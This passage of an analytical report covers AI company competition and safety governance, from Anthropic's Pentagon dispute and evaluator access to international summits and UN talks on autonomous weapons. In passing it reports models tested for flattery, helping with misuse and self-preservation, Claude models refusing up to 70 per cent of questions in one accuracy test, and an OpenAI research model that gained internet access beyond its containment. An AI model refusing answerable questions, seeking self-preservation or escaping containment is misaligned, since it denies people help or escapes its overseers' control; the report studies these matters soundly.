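3. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage or spy on military systems.
4. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified networks.

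Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. OpenAI agreed too, but said that it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and to AI directing autonomous weapons. The contract language that OpenAI published bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That limit depends on rules that the Pentagon partly writes. If a new version of Directive 3000.09 required less human control, OpenAI's limit would loosen too. Anthropic wanted a limit that the department could not change alone.

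Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

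Anthropic's decision to keep its rule on autonomous weapons is the clearest case of a company maintaining a safety standard when rivals were ready to take its business. It is evidence against the idea that competition forces every company to lower its standards. But standards can weaken across a market even if no company lowers its own, because a customer that can choose between suppliers can drop the strictest one. The Pentagon had much less reason to compromise once OpenAI and xAI had agreed to supply it, and Anthropic's rule gives no protection against autonomous weapons that other companies' models might run.

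The heaviest pressure on Anthropic came from the government rather than from competitors. A company can lose a contract through ordinary competition, but a supply-chain designation also threatens its business with other military contractors. If the Pentagon had just bought from OpenAI instead, Anthropic would have lost much less because of its limits, and the case would be better evidence about the effects of competition.

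### Rivals that work together on safety

In August 2025 the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. Each had given the other access with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested for behaviours including flattery, willingness to help with misuse and attempts at self-preservation. It found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more questions but made more mistakes.

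Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI staff had broken terms barring the use of Claude to build rival products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. The two companies could evidently cooperate on tests while competing for customers, but they tested models that were already on sale, so neither had to delay a release.

The Frontier Model Forum is a permanent organization through which competing AI companies cooperate on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities in their models. Rivals have reason to share this information even if they will not slow down for each other, because each company gives up little and benefits directly from hearing about new ways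 to defeat its safeguards.

Giving outside evaluators access to a company's internal systems is a bigger concession. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them access much like an employee's, and on October 15 the company announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had this access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its outside evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

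These agreements address the verification problem in the race models. METR now works inside both companies and could notice if one of them was not keeping its promises. This will help rivals trust each other only if METR can publish what it finds, and the companies decide what is too confidential to publish. They can presumably also end the agreements, since no law requires the agreements.

Amodei cites responses like OpenAI's as evidence of a "race to the top", in which competition raises standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he says he asks recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He adds that a race to the bottom is "very real" but that this is a powerful way to counteract it.

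The mechanism is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and many care about safety. But the evidence is mostly Amodei's own account, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some recruits name the practice to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that while Anthropic draws its rivals towards better safeguards, it also draws them into a faster race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). In the case of the evaluators, OpenAI may have been responding to the government, because the White House had also encouraged companies to take similar steps in the weeks between Amodei's promise and OpenAI's announcement.

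### Two pauses and how much time they gained

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed without live internet access for training and, as it explained in November, with a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pause shows that a company in a close race will stop for almost two weeks when its own containment fails. Such an accident threatens the company itself, so even the more pessimistic models of competition would predict some caution.

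Anthropic's delay is a better test because no accident forced it. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable.

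The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated how much these steps would slow the arrival of more powerful AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week delay would postpone it by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

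| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | – | – | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The figures for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic continues the practice throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. Research continues during a wait, with the company using its previous best model, which Gould and Bostock say is only slightly behind. The estimates are very uncertain, and both analyses rely on the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

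Six weeks without a new product could lose a company customers to a rival, even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. But investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have expected the delay to cost the company little, valued a reputation for care, or bought for unrelated reasons.

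Outsiders also struggle to tell whether Anthropic gave anything up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a false claim this public. METR's staff could help settle the question if their access covers the company's training schedule.

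### Companies that ask for rules

The clearest statement that competition prevents restraint is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that employees of frontier AI companies published in July and that now has 1,386 signatures. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, rather than asking for a pause itself, because nobody yet knows how to slow the whole field deliberately. The signatories are probably more worried than their colleagues, but they are well placed to see what their managers fear.

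On September 12, Amodei called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). AI had advanced so fast since the summer, he wrote, that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, answered that the companies didn't need the government's permission to slow down.

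Sacks was right that nothing stopped the companies from acting alone, as Anthropic's delay later confirmed. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma can want a rule for everyone and still refuse to be the only one following it. Lifland's estimate also suggests that one company's voluntary action was far too small to gain the extra year or two Amodei wanted.

Amodei's November essay proposes five elements for a law on frontier AI:

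- **Risk assessments.** Companies would have to assess a new frontier model whenever they begin training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Outside tests.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit.** Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
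- **Power to block.** The government could stop a release, or internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland agrees with several of the proposals but wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He argues that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. They disagree about competition between countries, which an American law cannot remove.

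Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape rules to keep out competitors. In remarks quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs but makers of small custom models cannot. His argument is plausible if the rules apply to everyone, since a $10 million audit would take 0.1 per cent of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $10 billion, and 20 per cent if it were $50 million.

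Much therefore depends on which companies a law covers. Amodei's proposals are for frontier companies, so a high enough threshold would exempt most small developers. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and courts to keep holding companies liable for negligence, and a company seeking protection would not obviously ask for either. But a threshold set too low would do the damage Sacks predicts, and Anthropic would benefit whatever Amodei's motives.

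On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord has four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was unimpressed and summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* notes that legislation could follow.

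The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on some:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor safety and hired an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Published a roadmap of technical controls, covering areas such as cyber and biological security |
| January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for internal controls and arranged board reviews |

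Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Common deadlines could still help if the companies are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, because each can see its rivals take the same steps at the same time. They would do little in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company gains by defecting whatever the others do. The companies also choose their own auditors, who may not want to displease a client. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law on the subject.

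### Competition or something else

Outsiders learn little from a voluntary commitment when a company keeps it with little sacrifice or drops it for several reasons at once. Suppose an observer thinks competition is equally likely to weaken standards greatly or to barely affect them. The percentages below are invented.

| What the observer sees | Chance if competition barely matters | Chance if it matters a lot | Observer's new belief that it matters a lot |
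|---|---|---|---|
| A company keeps publishing risk reports | 95% | 85% | 47% |
| A company drops a rule within three years | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| A company stops training for a year with no accident | 20% | 2% | 9% |

The strongest evidence that a company acts independently of its rivals is a costly step it would hardly ever take if they dictated its choices. No company has done anything comparable to the step in the third row. Anthropic's six-week delay is much weaker evidence. Its refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms may be a stronger sign of independence than the delay, because it lost the company business.

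Companies' written rules also don't fully show how they behave. Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause in February. The revised text required a pause only if the company judged that it was ahead and the risk was significant, but Anthropic still postponed a training run in November. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly gave testers less time without a matching change to its framework. Counting policy revisions would therefore understate Anthropic's caution and overstate OpenAI's.

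A company may tighten or loosen its safety standards when its risk estimates change. Amodei said he had become more worried since the summer of 2026, and Anthropic became more cautious while its rivals remained close behind. If companies had published their risk estimates before each decision, outsiders could check whether they weakened a safeguard after the estimated risk fell or while it stayed the same. Anthropic's risk reports could eventually provide such a record, if the company does not adjust the estimates to suit decisions it has already made.

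The timing of changes to companies' safety rules could help show whether competition caused them. If it did, companies should weaken a rule soon after a competitor catches up or releases a model with fewer safeguards, and more often when the rule delays a release than when it only requires a report. Comparing companies under the same government would help rule out political pressure as the cause. The most useful comparison would be between a rule that binds all competitors and a similar one that binds only some, since a company that keeps the first and drops the second is probably worried about its rivals.

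## What governments have agreed on general AI safety

A rule binding every frontier AI company would need the support of the United States and China, because nearly all of those companies are based in those two countries. Both countries signed the first international declaration on AI safety in 2023, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Neither agreement requires companies to test models or delay releases. Between 2023 and 2026, the focus of international AI meetings shifted from catastrophic risk to investment and access, then partly back to catastrophic risk.

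### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* that the United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration. The signers agreed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making it safe, including by testing it (*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*). The summit also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, in which independent experts review the evidence on risks.

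The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most specific promises of the series. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

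France left "safety" out of the name of its February 2025 summit, the AI Action Summit. Fifty-eight countries, including China, India and France, backed a declaration on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, Britain complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, while US Vice-President JD Vance warned delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back.

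The organisers of the Paris AI Summit gave safety little prominence. RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that companies and researchers presented their safety work in hotels around the city, while the summit relegated the International AI Safety Report to a back room. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* points out that the summit's declaration does not mention the report.

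The United States and Britain rejoined the signers at the New Delhi summit of February 2026. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists both, along with China and Russia. But Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration contains no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. The declaration presents secure and trustworthy AI mainly as a condition for gaining economic and social benefits. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomes this as a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI.

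| Meeting | Who signed | Who did not | Main safety content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | – | Special responsibility of frontier developers to test |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; 16 companies | China (ministers' statement) | Company safety frameworks; work on risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries | US, UK | Very little |
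| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations at first | – | Voluntary principles |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries at first, then 9; 10 companies | US, China, Google, Meta | Evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, incident alerts |

The number of signers tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the safety content of the declarations shrank. Most of the new signers have no company that could build a frontier model. Their governments may reasonably care more about getting access to AI and protecting jobs than about how an American company tests its next release, so a larger summit was likely to spend less time on testing.

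### Government institutes that test models

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. The institutes were meant to give governments their own expertise, so that officials would not have to rely on companies' accounts of their models. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1 before release.

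Ten members, including the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, formed an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China did not join. For the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 to find out why their results differed. A government that cannot reproduce another's test results has little reason to trust them, so this work has to come before any agreement that depends on testing.

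The British and American institutes and the international network have since dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, with a mandate that covers weapons, cyberattacks and crime but leaves out bias and free speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new instructions included assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, and in September it published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

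The British institute mostly changed its emphasis and kept testing for dangerous abilities and loss of control. The American institute changed more, because evaluating a rival's models to warn customers away from them is a form of competition, even if the tests are sound. China would be less likely to accept that institute's findings as neutral.

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies that deal only with non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for governments and others. Its first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

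Agreement ended in February 2026, when the UN General Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Days later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. This suggests that it objected less to international statements about AI than to international institutions that might later supervise AI.

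On November 23, 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The General Assembly can recommend such a framework but cannot impose it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that President Trump had spoken against global regulation of AI at a summit in Shenzhen four days before Guterres's call. A year is also very little time for the UN. After world leaders had agreed in principle to create the panel and the Dialogue, UN members took almost a year to negotiate them, even though neither body has power over anyone.

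### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, President Macron brought together a smaller group of about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers, many of them by video, and some of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The list stayed open, and a day later the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

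The signers made several promises that earlier summits had not:

- They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format.
- Developers will have mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use.
- Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.
- All of them will share information and warnings about serious incidents.

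Most of these promises are worded in ways that let signers avoid acting on them. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incidents, the signers recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but do not commit to setting one up. The declaration contains no deadlines and no common limit on risk. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak.

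The published texts differ on verification, the problem that matters most in the race models. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not. The omission may be an editing slip. The declaration does not specify who would do the verification.

The missing signatories weaken the Call more than its wording does. According to Stanciuc, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The Call covers OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, but Google can compete with them without having made the same promises.

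### What the United States and China have discussed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI but held no second round of talks. They returned to the subject in September 2026 during trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI".

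In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

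Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum. Bessent added that they had agreed on human involvement in major military decisions. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate AI dialogue planned for that month. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece published five days after the summit, still described it as scheduled for November.

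The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but it still lacks rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said who will staff it or what should happen after an alert. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what negotiators would have to settle: which events count as serious, how quickly each side must report them, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report.

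OpenAI's September pause, which was under way when the two governments announced the channel, shows why these details matter. An American official could reasonably decide that a model's limited internet access did not call for an alert, and a Chinese official who read about it later could reasonably disagree. Without an agreed threshold, the first incident that one government does not report could damage the trust the channel was supposed to build.

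### Measuring cooperation

Whether cooperation has declined since Bletchley depends on how it is measured. Judged by signatures, it appears to have grown until early 2026 and then fallen sharply, from 88 signatories to 9. But almost any government could sign the declaration that drew 88, while the one that drew 9 names specific duties. Counting signatures also hides the different reasons Britain and the United States had for refusing to sign in Paris, since Britain wanted more on security and the United States wanted less regulation.

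None of the summit declarations is binding, but two agreements made outside the summits are. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights binds the states that ratify it, but it has few provisions on frontier models and exempts national defence. The EU's AI Act is much stronger. It requires developers of the most capable models sold in Europe to assess the models' risks and report serious incidents to the EU. The Act shows that a group of states can impose common rules on foreign companies without US or Chinese consent if their market is large enough.

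Joint testing is a better measure of cooperation than declarations, because it takes staff and access to models, and governments have less reason to do it for show. By this measure, the network of AI safety institutes made real progress in 2024 and 2025, but only among friendly countries. A joint American and Chinese test of even one openly available model would be a bigger step than another declaration with 90 signers.

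Sharing incident reports would be the clearest sign of cooperation between rivals. A government that reports an incident admits a weakness, and its rival can later check whether it reported the incidents that became public. If each government reported 80 per cent of its serious incidents, the chance of three in a row going unreported would be under 1 per cent (0.2³), so three public incidents without an alert would be strong evidence that the channel was not working. This test requires governments to disclose that an alert was sent, even if they keep its contents secret, and neither government has promised to do so.

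On the evidence so far, governments turned from safety to other subjects in 2025, then returned to it in smaller groups in autumn 2026. The American position at the UN and the loss of the Seoul work on shared thresholds can be called a decline, but relations between the United States and China cannot, because the two countries had no channel for AI incidents before and have at least agreed to create one.

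### Rivalry and other explanations

Domestic politics explains the timing of the United States' move away from safety agreements better than rivalry with China does. Despite this rivalry, President Biden's government signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after tightening its restrictions on selling AI chips to China. The refusal in Paris came three weeks after Trump took office. Rivalry may have hardened that refusal, since DeepSeek's cheap and capable R1 model had alarmed American investors in the meantime. But Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI safety a week before that alarm, on his first day as president, and his party had promised to do so the previous summer.

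Industrial policy explains the hosts' choices. RUSI reports that at the Paris summit Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI and the EU announced a €200 billion fund. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) found the week in New Delhi "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". A host that wants companies to build data centres in its country has a reason not to fill the programme with warnings about their technology. Smaller economies also fear being left behind. A joint proposal in Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) warns that countries without their own frontier models or computing power face a choice between "dependence and weakness". Countries would compete for a share of the industry even if Washington and Beijing were on good terms.

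Neither explanation accounts for the return to safety in late 2026, when the same American president was in office and the rivalry was no milder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But AI looked more dangerous by then, after the heads of the leading companies had called for a slower pace and OpenAI had suffered its containment failure. Trump also signed the voluntary White House Accord that September. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which even selfish rivals show restraint when the shared danger is large enough.

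Rivalry helps explain the limits of what the two countries agreed. An alert channel and an exchange of testing methods don't make either country fall behind in AI development. Neither government has offered to require a delay before release, which would make it lose ground.

Yet the Paris Call also has no deadlines, even though neither the United States nor China signed it. Companies helped shape what they would sign, and several of the governments have domestic developers to protect, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Weak terms alone are therefore not evidence of rivalry between the United States and China.

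Britain may provide a better test, because it wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Suppose it proposed that companies in every member country must pass the same tests before releasing a frontier model, and that inspectors would check compliance. If the United States accepted on condition that China did too, fear of falling behind was probably the main obstacle. If the United States refused even if China agreed, and it trusted the inspections, the obstacle would more likely be its opposition to regulation itself.

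## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

The AI summits mostly left weapons to other forums. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but still have no binding rules. In September 2026 they agreed on what a set of rules might contain. In November they extended the talks by two years to write the rules, without deciding whether they would be legally binding.

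### How the convention works

The CCW dates from 1980. Its main text is largely procedural, and the bans and restrictions appear in separate protocols that each state can choose to join. One protocol restricts incendiary weapons. Another, agreed in 1995, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the laser ban because states adopted it before armies had made much use of such lasers. The newest protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing munitions left behind after a war.

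The parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). If each party independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance of at least one objection would be about 72 per cent (1 − 0.99¹²⁸).

A veto is most useful to a government that wants no new rules, because it gets what it wants if the talks produce nothing, while supporters of a treaty lose years. But those supporters can take the subject to a forum where no state has a veto. This gives Russia, the United States and India some reason to keep the Geneva talks going, and all three insist that Geneva is the right place for the talks.

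Panama has suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties (65 states) call a conference on a new protocol. In August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that had said they were ready to negotiate, just enough if they all supported a conference. Article 8 could therefore start negotiations over Russia's objections, but the conference would probably still have to adopt the protocol by consensus, which would let Russia block it.

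### From expert meetings to an agreed text

The parties held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then created the Group of Governmental Experts, which any party can attend. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. One is that these weapons are subject to humanitarian law, the part of international law that limits how wars are fought, mainly to protect civilians. Another is that people remain responsible for using the weapons.

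In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations (2025)). An instrument can be a binding treaty or a political declaration, so this wording let supporters of either take part. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, who introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks.

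Support for starting negotiations grew in the meantime. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The parties' annual meeting that year did little to speed up the process. It lasted 31 minutes, and delegations skipped the general debate (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*).

The group adopted its report by consensus on the evening of September 4, 2026, its last scheduled day. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2026), opens with the ground rule that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus." This rule helps explain how the text could still change in the final week, because it let a state reopen any paragraph until the end, even one that everyone had provisionally accepted. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental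 changes at the last minute.

### What the September report contains

In den Bosch summarised the report at a preparatory meeting a week later. According to a transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the agreed elements are:

- the working characterisation of autonomous weapons
- a statement that humanitarian law applies to these weapons, with related prohibitions and regulations
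- a requirement for control and human judgement, to ensure that their use complies with the law
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, including measures against bias
- measures on responsibility, which people cannot transfer to a machine

Most states that want rules favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. They disagree about whether the group's report takes this approach. France and Spain said that it does, Cuba regretted that it does not, and Brazil said that late changes had diluted the prohibitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said the report mostly recalls general principles and existing rules. If that is right, the report's prohibitions add little to existing law. For example, humanitarian law already prohibits using a weapon in a crowded town if it cannot tell soldiers from civilians.

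The ICRC wanted two bans that would go further, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. Both had broad support in the group but were dropped.

The final text also no longer mentions ethical considerations or traceability, which would let investigators reconstruct why a weapon attacked. Ireland regretted that the text had dropped a requirement for new legal reviews after a weapon is modified. Norway regretted that it lacked a rule requiring a human to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets.

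The dropped rule on modifications would have mattered in practice. Suppose an army tests a drone and its lawyers approve it for attacking tanks in open country. A month later, a software update enables it to recognise lorries too. Lorries often carry civilians, so the earlier review is of little use in judging whether the updated drone is lawful. The United States said the group needed more time to discuss the review of modified systems, which suggests that the rule could return.

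Turkey accepted the report only on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations. Turkey also said that references to control did not mean constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript of the group's last day. A state that shares this reading could launch a drone that searches for targets on its own for hours and still say that a human was in control.

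### Why the text hardly touches escalation

In den Bosch's summary of the report does not mention escalation. The CCW exists to restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and humanitarian law mostly concerns how an army fights, not whether its actions make a war more likely. An accurate swarm that hit only military airfields could comply with every element in the summary and still give both sides in a crisis a strong reason to attack first.

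Some humanitarian rules would limit escalation as a side effect. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended limits on how long an autonomous weapon may operate, over what area and at what scale, and that people be able to intervene and switch it off. It proposed these measures mainly to protect civilians, but a weapon that must stop after an hour, or that its operators can recall, is also less likely to keep fighting after a ceasefire, as the submarine does in Leys's scenario. A limit on scale would work like the cap on force that ends a flash war. If the next round of talks restored such limits, the CCW could reduce the risk of escalation even if it never discussed that risk.

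The United States also proposed that states voluntarily share how they apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, which it called a confidence-building measure. A rival that knows what rules the other side has given its commanders may recognise an accident more easily. However, a state could describe its legal procedures in detail without revealing when its weapons return fire, which is what the rival would most need to know in a crisis.

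### What governments want, and why

Russia says existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, and it sees no convincing argument for preventive bans or restrictions. It argues that these weapons could reduce the harm done in war and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. At the September meeting, it wanted the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions".

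The United States also opposes binding rules. Jurist reports that it favoured voluntary norms at the November conference. In September it had asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more sessions and with subgroups on legal and technical questions. One of its proposed subjects was how existing law applies to the use of these weapons. Three years of expert talks had not settled what the law requires, which weakens the argument that existing law is enough. A treaty is not necessarily the answer, since a detailed non-binding manual could also clarify the law.

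India wants the group to continue its deliberations without hurry. It warned against stigmatising new technologies and said that states live in "different security realities"; India itself borders two nuclear-armed rivals. Israel wants more talks within the CCW and stressed that the September report leaves open what form any instrument should take.

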